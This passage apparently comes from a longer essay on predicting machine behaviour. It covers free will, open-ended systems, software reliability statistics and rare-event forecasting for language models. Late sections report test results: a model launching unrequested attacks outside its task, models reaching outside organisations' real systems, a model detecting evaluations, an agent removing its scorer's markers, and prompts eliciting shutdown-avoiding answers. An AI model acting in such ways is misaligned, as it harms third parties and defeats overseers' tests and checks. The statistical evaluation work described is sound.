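*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) argues that such a set should include every value between its members. If the urn might hold 20 black balls or 21, somebody might have tossed a fair coin to choose between the two, which would make the probability of black 20.5/90. Coins with other biases give every other value in between, so the probability of black can be any number from 0 to 2/3.

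Ordinary probability is the special case in which the set has one member, as with the 70/30 robot. At the other extreme, if someone knows only that a robot will go left or right, the set contains every distribution over the two turns. The urn's set lies between these extremes.

Anyone who keeps drawing from the same urn and putting the ball back will eventually learn b. But if a stranger swaps some of the balls before every draw, past draws may be no guide to the next one. The uncertainty in both cases belongs to a particular observer, and the stranger who fills the urn doesn't share it. Aaronson asks whether any physical system is this unpredictable to every possible observer.

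### Free and mechanistic systems

Aaronson calls a system *free* if no outside observer could predict it, even probabilistically, by any method that the laws of physics allow and that leaves the system intact. He calls every other system *mechanistic*. He suspects that free will requires this kind of freedom, but he distinguishes the two and considers part of free will beyond the reach of science.

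His formal definition describes a kind of contest. The observer knows what type of system she faces. She watches it for a while, gets a copy of every input that reaches it, and may examine it in any way that doesn't destroy it. She then writes down a rule that gives, for whatever inputs come later, a probability for each thing the system might do. The error in her rule is

d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where the pᵢ are her probabilities and the qᵢ are the true ones. If a robot really turns left 70 per cent of the time and she predicts 68 per cent, d is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. The system is mechanistic if, for every margin of error, some observer could get d below it after a finite time, with as small a risk of failure as we like.

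The "true" probabilities are those that a godlike intelligence would assign if it knew the exact state of the system and its surroundings. On this definition, a free system has true probabilities like any other system, and it is free because nobody inside the universe could find them out.

A radioactive atom fails the test because physicists can give the probability that it will decay in any period, even though nobody can say when it will. Experience confirms these probabilities. Of a million atoms, about 500,000 will decay within one half-life, and the count will seldom be off by more than 1,000. Aaronson therefore thinks that quantum randomness by itself has nothing to do with freedom.

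Probabilities can probably describe the unpredictability of weather, even though weather is chaotic. Aaronson imagines a forecaster who has measured every molecule in the atmosphere as precisely as physics allows and calculates a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on some day next year. One more butterfly might determine whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change her figure, which already averages over a huge number of ways the small details could turn out. He thinks brains may be different. A neuron fires only if its incoming signals exceed a threshold, so one microscopic event might change the probability of a decision that affects the rest of a person's life.

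Digital computers are his standard example of mechanistic systems. An observer can read a computer's whole memory, observe its inputs and run the same program elsewhere. If the computer contains a quantum random number generator, she can't predict each output, but she can calculate how likely each one is. The 70/30 robot is therefore mechanistic whatever the source of its random numbers, and so is a language model that samples its words. Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of his small program from outside, but it is also mechanistic, because under this test the observer may open the machine and use unlimited computing time.

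### Copying a program and copying a quantum state

An engineer can predict the delivery robot's next turn by copying its program and memory onto a slightly faster computer and feeding in the sensor readings she expects. Aaronson argues that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of a system from a copy of it, since both respond to every situation in the same way. A system that nobody could predict would therefore have to be impossible to copy.

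As far as anyone knows, only quantum mechanics fundamentally limits copying. A *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the combination, so it reveals very little about α and β. No physical process can turn one qubit in an unknown state into two qubits in that state, a result called the *no-cloning theorem*.

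The proof is short. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a process acts on a combination by acting on each part separately. A copier has to turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩, so it must turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two independent copies of the original qubit would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These can match only if α or β is zero, in which case the qubit was just an ordinary bit.

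The theorem applies only to *unknown* states. A physicist who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another in the same state and calculate the probability of each outcome of any measurement on it. Aaronson therefore looks for qubits whose state nobody could have known, which he calls *freebits*. A photon from a laser would not qualify if an observer could have inspected the laser beforehand and worked out the photon's state. A freebit's state has to trace back to the beginning of the universe without depending on anything that an observer could have measured without disturbing it. To matter for human freedom, a freebit would also have to change the outcome of a decision in somebody's brain.

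Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. His best candidates for carrying freebits are photons left over from the early universe, but these only began travelling freely some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and he can't say how a freebit would have survived the heat until then. A person deep in a mine, shielded from these photons, would also seem to lose her freedom while she was there. He also concedes that people are often easy to predict. He once wrote a crude program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

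Aaronson's picture would be false if outsiders could assign probabilities to people's choices as accurately as they can for a computer with a random number generator. It would also be false if every quantum state that affects the brain depended on something measurable, or if the effects took too long to build up. Aaronson would accept ten seconds between a quantum event and the resulting brain activity, but not a year.

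### Outcomes that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman claims that nobody can list the possible outcomes of evolution in advance, whereas with Ellsberg's urn the outcomes are known and only the odds are missing. One of his examples in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) is the swim bladder, which appeared only after there were fish with lungs. He asks whether anyone could say in advance which features of today's organisms will turn out to be useful for something new. Without a list of possible outcomes, he argues, there is nothing to assign probabilities to. Uncertainty of this kind could not be described by a set of distributions either.

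Kauffman calls whatever is one step away from what exists now the *adjacent possible*. According to *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), each step into it creates further possibilities. A chess move also opens up new moves, but the rules fix every legal position before the game starts. In the systems Kauffman has in mind, as *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) puts it, the space of possible states itself changes. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) expresses this as a condition:

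P(t+1) \ P(t) ≠ ∅

Here P(t) is the set of things possible at time t, and the condition requires at least one new member at the next step.

In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Kauffman argues that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, search for new ones. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner could rent out the spear for a share of the catch. His reasons are that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) also claims that nobody can list all the objects that could serve a given use.

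Kauffman, Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger apply the argument to artificial intelligence. They think that organisms can discover uses that were not listed in advance, while an algorithm is confined to what its symbols already represent. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that an organism sets its own goals, and that its goals, its actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another in a way that no algorithm fully captures. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so.

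A robot can benefit from a possibility that nobody listed. *Emergence of Organisms* describes hypothetical robots that sweep a room where bumps in the floor tend to be near the charging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent in its aluminium body that happens to fit the bumps, so it finds the sockets faster. This opportunity comes from the robot's body and the room, not from its program.

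### The reply from computability

An algorithm can list the uses of a screwdriver even though they have no natural order. It can print every string of one character, then every string of two, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length. Every use that somebody could describe in English will eventually appear, including making the screwdriver into a fish spear and renting the spear out.

The list will also contain much nonsense, so the hard part is recognising the real uses. Some recognition tasks cannot be done by any algorithm. Turing proved in 1936, for example, that no algorithm can determine for every program whether that program will ever stop. But his proof requires an exact definition of "stop", whereas "use of a screwdriver" has no exact definition. If the uses are as indefinite as Kauffman says, he can't prove that they are uncomputable.

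The comparison with organisms is also open to question. If people can do something that no algorithm can, human bodies must do something that no computer could simulate. Aaronson sees no theoretical or empirical reason to think that the laws of physics let brains, or anything else, solve uncomputable problems. Kauffman's supporters could answer that finding a new use isn't a mathematical problem with a defined solution. That is a fair answer, but then computability theory doesn't show that machines can't find new uses. Evolutionary programs have already found a way to walk on elbows and a use for disconnected parts of a chip, neither of which any designer had listed.

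Kauffman's claim is easier to defend if he means only that nobody can write a *usable* list. In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, a talk for Australia's defence research agency, Reid notes that even theories of strongly chaotic systems assume a complete set of possible outcomes, which engineers can't expect to have in the real world. He counts a machine as autonomous only to the extent that it copes with what nobody predicted. By that standard, he said, there were no autonomous systems fit for military operations.

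### The Bayesian reply

Some Bayesians hold that a single distribution is always the right way to represent uncertainty. For Ellsberg's urn, they might treat all 61 mixtures as equally likely, which makes the probability of black 1/3, the same as red. They can still distinguish known odds from unknown ones by how the probabilities change with evidence. Drawing a red ball and putting it back leaves the probability of red at 1/3, but doing the same with a black ball raises the probability of black to about 0.45. This is because mixtures with many black balls have become more likely.

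The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a coin can remove the unknown odds altogether. If a player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow, her chance of winning is

½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3

whatever b is.

The main Bayesian argument also concerns betting. Suppose a player will pay 40 cents for a ticket on each of the three colours, and each ticket pays $1 if its colour comes up. A bookmaker who sells her all three takes $1.20 and pays out $1, so the player loses 20 cents whichever colour comes up. She can rule out such sure losses, known as *Dutch books*, only if her prices obey the rules of probability. Bayesians add that the bets a person accepts will reveal her opinion about black, even if she claims to have none.

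Aaronson replies that the argument assumes a rational person will take at least one side of any bet. A player who thinks in ranges could refuse either to buy or to sell the ticket on black for 30 cents, and then she would have no bet to lose. He also points out that Bayesians may start from different probabilities. Almost everyone would assign a probability of ½ to the last digit of the Dow Jones average being even three weeks from now. Each person can also name a probability for contact with extraterrestrials within 500 years, but there is no agreed way to choose between those figures.

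The *universal prior* is meant to give every observer the same starting point. It covers every program that might have produced the observations, and gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. This also partly answers Kauffman, since programs, like sentences, can be listed by length. An observer who starts from these weights and updates them will, in the long run, predict about as well as if she had known the right program. But before that, she may make about as many serious mistakes as the program has bits. Aaronson supposes that a brain takes 10¹⁴ bits to describe, which is about 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life. At that size, a lifetime would be too short for her to learn to predict a person this well.

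Bayesians can also deal with unlisted outcomes by adding "something else" to the list and estimating its probability. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this that he credited to Turing. Suppose the delivery robot has logged 1,000 obstacles, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next obstacle will be of a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. So Kauffman is wrong if he means that nobody can ever give a probability to an outcome not yet described. However, the estimate is reliable only if obstacles keep arising in the hospital in the same way, and it does not show what the new obstacle will be.

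### Uncertainty that comes in through the inputs

The delivery robot has no freedom of its own in Aaronson's sense. Engineers can copy its program and memory, and if it contains a quantum device, they know how the device prepares its states and can calculate the odds. But the robot also responds to people. Suppose it goes left unless a trolley blocks the left corridor, in which case it goes right. The staff leave trolleys where they like, and no one can narrow the chance of a blockage further than between 0.1 and 0.4. The chance that the robot goes left is then between 0.6 and 0.9, even though its rule is deterministic.

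A random draw inside the robot doesn't remove this uncertainty. If the robot takes a clear left corridor only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of a left turn is still between 0.42 and 0.63. The odds would be exact only if the robot ignored the trolleys, and then it would sometimes run into them.

Aaronson regards an extreme case of this kind as the most serious objection to his picture. In it, a deterministic program converses as well as a person, but breaks ties between equally good replies using the movements of a gerbil in a box. If nobody can give odds for the gerbil's movements, nobody can give odds for the program's replies either. Without the gerbil, anyone with a copy of the program can predict what it will say. It seems absurd that a gerbil could give a program its freedom. Aaronson answers that the gerbil is part of the program's surroundings, because someone could replace it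 with a random number generator and leave the program unchanged. In a brain, the source of the unpredictability may be inseparable from the thinking, though nobody yet knows whether it is.

Engineers need to know which kind of uncertainty they face, as another of Aaronson's examples shows. Suppose the robot's software crashes whenever a certain variable equals 3456. If the variable comes from a generator that picks numbers at random from 0 to 9,999, the robot will crash about once in 10,000 draws. If it is a delivery code that a porter types in, nobody can say how often the robot will crash, because 3456 may be the only code that porter ever uses.

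## What can be predicted about each kind of machine?

For a deterministic machine, an engineer can predict exactly what will happen with any input she has already tried in the same state, though this covers much less than people tend to expect. For a stochastic machine, she can predict how often each result will occur. An open-ended machine will sooner or later do something not on her list of possible results, and at best she can estimate how likely the next run is to produce something new.

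### Trying every input

If a deterministic delivery robot finds the left corridor blocked and reverses into the lift lobby, it will do the same whenever it is in the same state and receives the same inputs. One run is therefore enough to predict its behaviour in that case, but reveals little about other cases, even similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, contrast software with mechanical and electrical systems, where engineers can usually extrapolate from one set of conditions to another. A bridge that has carried ten tonnes will carry nine, but a program that works when a trolley stands 8 or 10 centimetres from the wall may still fail at 9.

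Nobody can test every case. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 10²² years. The robot's camera has far more possible inputs. Even for a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, the number of possible pictures has over 24,000 digits.

The tester also has to consider what the robot has stored. If the robot counts milliseconds since startup in a 32-bit counter, the count returns to zero after 49.7 days. A fault that this triggers won't appear in a week of testing, whatever inputs the tester tries.

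### Proving something about all inputs

A proof can cover every input at once. The Borland generator multiplies by an odd number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³². It has more than four billion states, but a short proof shows that its output alternates between odd and even numbers whichever state it starts from. Multiplying by an odd number keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even. Adding 1 then switches odd to even and even to odd, and subtracting multiples of 2³² doesn't change this because 2³² is even. The proof would be just as short for a generator with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

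Littlewood and Strigini recommend using a formal description of the robot's program to prove that certain failures cannot happen as long as the actual software keeps the properties of that description. Another program could break that condition by mistakenly writing into the robot's memory, so they also recommend hardware that keeps programs apart.

The description may also leave out part of the world. An engineer can prove that the robot stops whenever its laser scanner detects an obstacle, but the robot may still drive into a glass door that the scanner misses. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that existing safety techniques assume designers can analyse all the causes of danger beforehand, which is unrealistic for autonomous systems because their surroundings are too complex. They see simulation and testing as the only feasible way to judge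 such a system as a whole.

A program can be too complex for a tool to check even when the whole program is available. Littlewood and Strigini describe the analysis of the safety software for the Sizewell nuclear reactor, probably the largest analysis anyone had carried out with a tool called Malpas. It found some problems, reportedly none that affected safety, but parts of the software were too complex for the tool. In the end, experts had to judge how much weight to give the analysis.

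A better tool would have handled more of the Sizewell software, but no tool can handle every program. Suppose a checker could read any robot's program and determine whether the robot will ever turn right. We could give it a robot that first runs some other program P without moving, and turns right only when P has finished. We could then use the checker to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. In the 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

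Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A deterministic robot with fixed memory and no new input eventually repeats itself, so a checker could in principle follow it until then. This doesn't help much, since a robot with 300 bits of memory can take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps before it repeats. A more useful exception is that an engineer needs a proof about only one program, while the theorem rules out a single checker for all programs. She can write her program so that the proof is easy. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers in other fields have always limited their designs in this way, because they had to show that a structure was safe before anyone used it.

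### When nothing is quicker than running the program

The output of some programs can be predicted without running every step. The small generator that starts 7, 6, 1, 8 repeats every 16 steps, and 1,000 divided by 16 leaves a remainder of 8. The number it reaches after 1,000 steps is therefore the one it reaches after 8, which is 15.

No forecaster can correctly predict what every program will do in fewer steps than the program itself takes. Suppose one could do this for every robot's next turn. An engineer could install it in a robot that forecasts its own next turn and then does the opposite, so the forecast would be wrong.

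The argument doesn't show which useful programs lack a shortcut, but cryptographers have built some for which nobody has found one without secret information. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed encrypting a message so that unlocking it would take years of repeated squaring, where each squaring needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows the prime factors of a certain large number can compute the final result quickly. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to do the squarings one at a time.

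An engineer who has such a program's inputs can still predict its behavior by running a copy on a faster computer, but she seldom has the delivery robot's inputs in advance.

### Why deterministic software fails at random

A deterministic program either has no faults and never fails, or fails every time it receives certain inputs. Reliability engineers call such failures *systematic*, to separate them from the random breakdowns of worn parts. Littlewood and Strigini think the word misleads people into believing that they don't need probabilities for software. It correctly describes how a fault causes a failure, but a user doesn't know which inputs will come next, and nobody knows which untried inputs will cause a failure, since the engineers would fix the fault if they knew. Failures therefore occur at random from the user's point of view.

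Suppose the robot freezes whenever there is a bed in the lift lobby and the lift door is half open. An engineer can reproduce this fault at will. If the combination occurs irregularly, on average once in 2,000 visits to the lobby, and the robot makes 100 visits a day, it will freeze about once every 20 days. The chance that it freezes at least once in a given week is about 30 per cent. Hospital staff could not tell this robot from one whose loose wire makes it freeze just as often.

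How often the robot freezes depends on both the robot and the hospital. In a hospital where porters routinely park beds in the lobby, the same program might freeze once in 50 visits, or twice a day. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes this dependence as one of the main problems with reliability testing. An *operational profile* is the mix of inputs a program receives in use, and a test result holds only for the profile used in the test. Bishop's method calculates a worst-case reliability bound for a new profile from how much more or less often each part of the program would run.

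Even in one hospital, a single rate can be misleading. As the robot moves slowly past a parked bed, it takes hundreds of nearly identical pictures, so if one triggers the fault, the next probably will too. There may be no rate at all if the inputs follow no stable pattern, as with the delivery codes that porters type in.

### How much does a clean test record prove?

The rate is also what an engineer has to estimate for a stochastic machine, and the same calculation works for both. Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

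(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a machine completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 such runs the bound is 0.3 per cent, so the machine could still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show this.

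The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.3 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would have no failures. Saying that the rate is *probably* below 0.3 per cent also requires a prior opinion about the robot. Someone who first thought every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would end up 95 per cent sure of almost exactly the same bound.

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. Littlewood and Strigini therefore say that it takes 4,600 runs without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 times that it is needed. Some nuclear protection systems have to meet a target of once in 10,000, which requires 46,000 such runs, a large but feasible amount of testing.

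Flight-control software for airliners is usually required to have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Littlewood and Strigini cite estimates of between one failure in 10 million hours and one in 100 million for some aircraft software, but these came from aircraft already long in service, and regulators need the assurance before an aircraft carries passengers.

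Short tests prove very little. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that GPT-6.2 Astra completed in all 12 of its runs. By the same reasoning as before, a model that fails 22 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of such a record. (With so few runs, the rule of three is a little off and gives 25 per cent.)

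The rule also requires the test runs to resemble ordinary use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish *debug testing*, which is done to find faults to fix, from *operational testing*, which is done to measure how reliable the software is. A tester who parks beds in the most awkward places will probably find faults sooner, but her failure count doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail on a normal day.

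After a repair, the count may have to start again from zero, because the repair could have introduced a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer who has tested a language model on 1,000 questions may need to predict its behaviour on 100,000. The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each question by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a freshly sampled answer will show some unwanted behaviour. Two questions that have produced only harmless answers so far may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion.

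Most of the risk often comes from the few worst questions, so the method forecasts how bad the worst question will be in a larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Under an assumption from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, −ln Q(n) falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose Q(100) is 0.001 and Q(1,000) is 0.01. The values of −ln Q are then 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it again gives 3.07 for 10,000 questions, a probability of about 0.05, and applying it once more gives 2.05 for 100,000 questions, a probability of about 0.13. A behaviour that appeared in at most one in 100 answers to any test question would then appear in about one in eight answers to the worst question in actual use. Jones and colleagues find the factor by fitting a straight line to the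 ten worst test questions.

The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, mainly by forecasting whether they would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. It used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

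In another experiment, they forecast how many system prompts (the standing instructions that set a model up for a job) would make the model choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that would give it power or keep it from being switched off. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

Small risks can also add up over many questions. If each of a million questions has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the total risk was high although no single question was likely to produce the behaviour.

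The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, while a widely used model may answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but could not check it. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source. But people who want a forbidden answer keep changing their questions until one works, so their questions may grow less and less like the test questions.

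The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, but a tester would have to sample about a million answers to see a one-in-a-million answer even once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive sampling, which usually approaches a rare event in stages. If six stages each have a one-in-ten chance, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, and a few hundred samples are enough to measure each stage. Text is hard to push towards an event in small steps because it consists of separate tokens, so the paper's method works on the numbers inside the network. The paper suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

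### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. The first always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, while the second has a one in ten chance of failing on any task. People can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does. The second agent has only a 59 per cent chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

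Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with a measure they call outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The first agent scores 1, and the second averages about 0.71.

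An agent that never completes anything also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. With only five runs, an erratic agent also tends to score too high. An agent with a ½ probability of completing each task on any given run would score 0.2 on average, but its score would approach 0 over a very large number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general research and office tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature to 0 so that any variation came from rounding and server load rather than sampling. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so their scores may also reflect variation from sampling.

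All the models, including the newest, had low outcome consistency. From run to run, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Over the two years, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. The results come from only two sets of tasks, each run with one software setup, and another setup might have given different results.

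An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could indicate when it had failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, the stated confidence is closer to the actual success rate, so tasks rated at 80 per cent confidence succeed about 80 per cent of the time. But if an agent reported 80 per cent after every task and succeeded on 80 per cent of them, its confidence would match its success rate perfectly without helping users find the failures. To help them, the agent must report higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Recent models have generally improved at this on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on the general ones.

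### Rates belong to the conditions of the test

On 28 September 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests used a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

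A reader can use these figures to calculate what to expect over many runs under the same conditions, but not to predict what will happen in the next run. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is about 97 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol.

Even the ranking of the models can change under other conditions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports a different simulation, which recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Astra looked better behaved in that simulation. The two tests counted different things in different settings, so both results can be correct, and neither is a general rate of misbehaviour.

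An average rate can also hide a condition that the behaviour depends on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations. That is about one in 47,000 runs, and at that rate a test of 1,000 runs would miss the behaviour 98 per cent of the time. But Help Net Security explains that a misconfiguration had left one test environment connected to the open internet. Runs without that connection could hardly have produced an incident, so the rate among connected runs was presumably higher.

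The hardest condition to reproduce is that the model isn't in a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its results, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. Evaluators at Apollo Research, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, had early access to Astra and concluded that it recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. More runs of the same kind would not solve this problem, because they would only give a more exact rate of misbehaviour for a model that can tell it is in a test.

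### How likely is an outcome that nobody has seen?

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing what to count, and with an open-ended machine, nobody has yet identified some of the outcomes that matter. Sifakis and Harel make a related point about testing, which currently relies on a model of the system and well-defined goals for each test. They think autonomous systems will need much more powerful methods and a new account of what counts as success.

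An engineer can still use Good's method, now called the *Good–Turing estimate*, to estimate the chance that the next run will produce a new outcome. If 40 outcomes have each occurred exactly once in the delivery robot's 1,000 runs, that chance is about 40/1,000, or 4 per cent.

To see why this works, suppose the engineer picks one of the 1,000 runs in the log at random. There is a 4 per cent chance that its outcome is new compared with the other 999, because 40 of the runs had an outcome that appears nowhere else in the log. If the next run is like a run picked from the log, its chance of being new should be about the same. The count of 40 could easily have been a dozen higher or lower by luck, so the true chance is probably between 3 and 5 per cent.

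The estimate is for the next run and doesn't stretch very far. Each new outcome joins the list and is no longer new when it comes up again, so the next 1,000 runs should bring fewer than 40 new outcomes. In 1956 Good and George Toulmin worked out how many to expect in m further runs after n runs:

N₁(m/n) − N₂(m/n)² + N₃(m/n)³ − …

where N₁ is the number of outcomes seen once, N₂ the number seen twice, and so on. If 40 outcomes occurred once, 15 twice and 6 three times, and none occurred four or more times except some very common ones, the next 1,000 runs should bring about 40 − 15 + 6 = 31 new outcomes. When m is larger than n, the powers of m/n grow quickly and small errors in the counts swamp the answer. An engineer who wants to know how many surprises a million runs will bring can't learn it this way from 1,000.

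The engineer also has to decide what counts as the same outcome. If she records only "stopped for furniture", few outcomes will occur just once, but if she records the position of every chair, each run will be unique and the estimate will be 100 per cent. The categories are obvious for a robot that only turns left or right, but for a machine that invents new kinds of behaviour, she has to choose them before seeing what they need to cover.

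A low estimate isn't necessarily reassuring either. If every outcome in the log has occurred at least twice, the formula gives zero, but something new can still happen. Even if the robot did the same thing in all 1,000 runs, the chance of something else on the next run could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious a new outcome would be. With a 4 per cent chance of something new, the robot might meet a new kind of trolley in the corridor, or it might enter the operating theatre.

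The calculation is valid only if the next run is like the earlier ones. If the hospital opens a new wing, the log contains no runs from that wing, so the old 4 per cent figure cannot be used to predict runs there. The same is true if an engineer installs new software or the robot learns to use the lifts.

Counts of past outcomes cannot give probabilities for some behaviour of open-ended machines, because these machines keep changing. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept rewriting its coding agents, so by the eightieth round it was testing programs that had not existed in the first. One of those agents removed the markers that its scoring program relied on, and a count of earlier outcomes could not have given a sensible probability for that. AISI regards information about past incidents as valuable for assessing new models, but it calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent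 and open technical question.

An engineer can check whether her estimate still holds by counting new outcomes, but only after they have happened. If the chance of something new is 4 per cent on each run, the next 100 runs should produce about four new outcomes or slightly fewer. If they produce 15, the machine or its surroundings have almost certainly changed, and she needs to start a new log.

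## How should each kind of machine be controlled?

How to control a machine usually depends more on what the engineer knows about the events it will meet than on whether it is deterministic or stochastic. If she knows the odds of those events, she can choose the plan with the best average result. If she knows only which events are possible, she can guard against the worst of them. Neither method covers an event that nobody has listed, and an open-ended machine can produce such events itself. She needs safeguards against those events that don't rely on predicting them, such as feedback, limits on what the machine may do and a safe way to stop.

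### One choice between two routes

The delivery robot can reach a ward by two routes. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B takes 5 minutes when it is clear and 60 when something blocks it, because the robot then waits for a porter. If the chance of a blockage is p, route B takes on average

5(1 − p) + 60p = 5 + 55p minutes

If p is known to be 5 per cent, B takes 7.75 minutes on average, which is less than A's 10. The averages are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A planner who considers only the worst case compares A's 10 minutes with B's 60 and chooses A, whatever p is.

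*Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, gives both rules in general form. The robot chooses an action u, here a route. "Nature", meaning everything the robot doesn't control, chooses θ, here clear or blocked. The cost L(u, θ) is the time taken. Worst-case planning picks the u with the smallest value of

max over θ of L(u, θ)

and expected-value planning picks the u with the smallest value of

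Σ P(θ) L(u, θ), added up over all θ

The expected-value rule requires enough past observations to estimate P(θ), and a reason to think the odds will stay the same. LaValle calls it dangerous to treat all the possibilities as equally likely when there is no data. Equal odds would give B an average of 32.5 minutes. Splitting "blocked" into "blocked by a bed" and "blocked by a trolley" would raise that average to 41.7 minutes, although nothing in the corridor had changed.

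*Sequential Decision Theory* (LaValle, 2020) points out that a good average helps over many trips, but no single trip is predictable. The average may also be the wrong thing to minimise. If the robot carries a blood sample that spoils after 15 minutes, A always arrives in time and B fails once in 20 trips. If the sample spoils after 8 minutes, only B has a chance of arriving in time.

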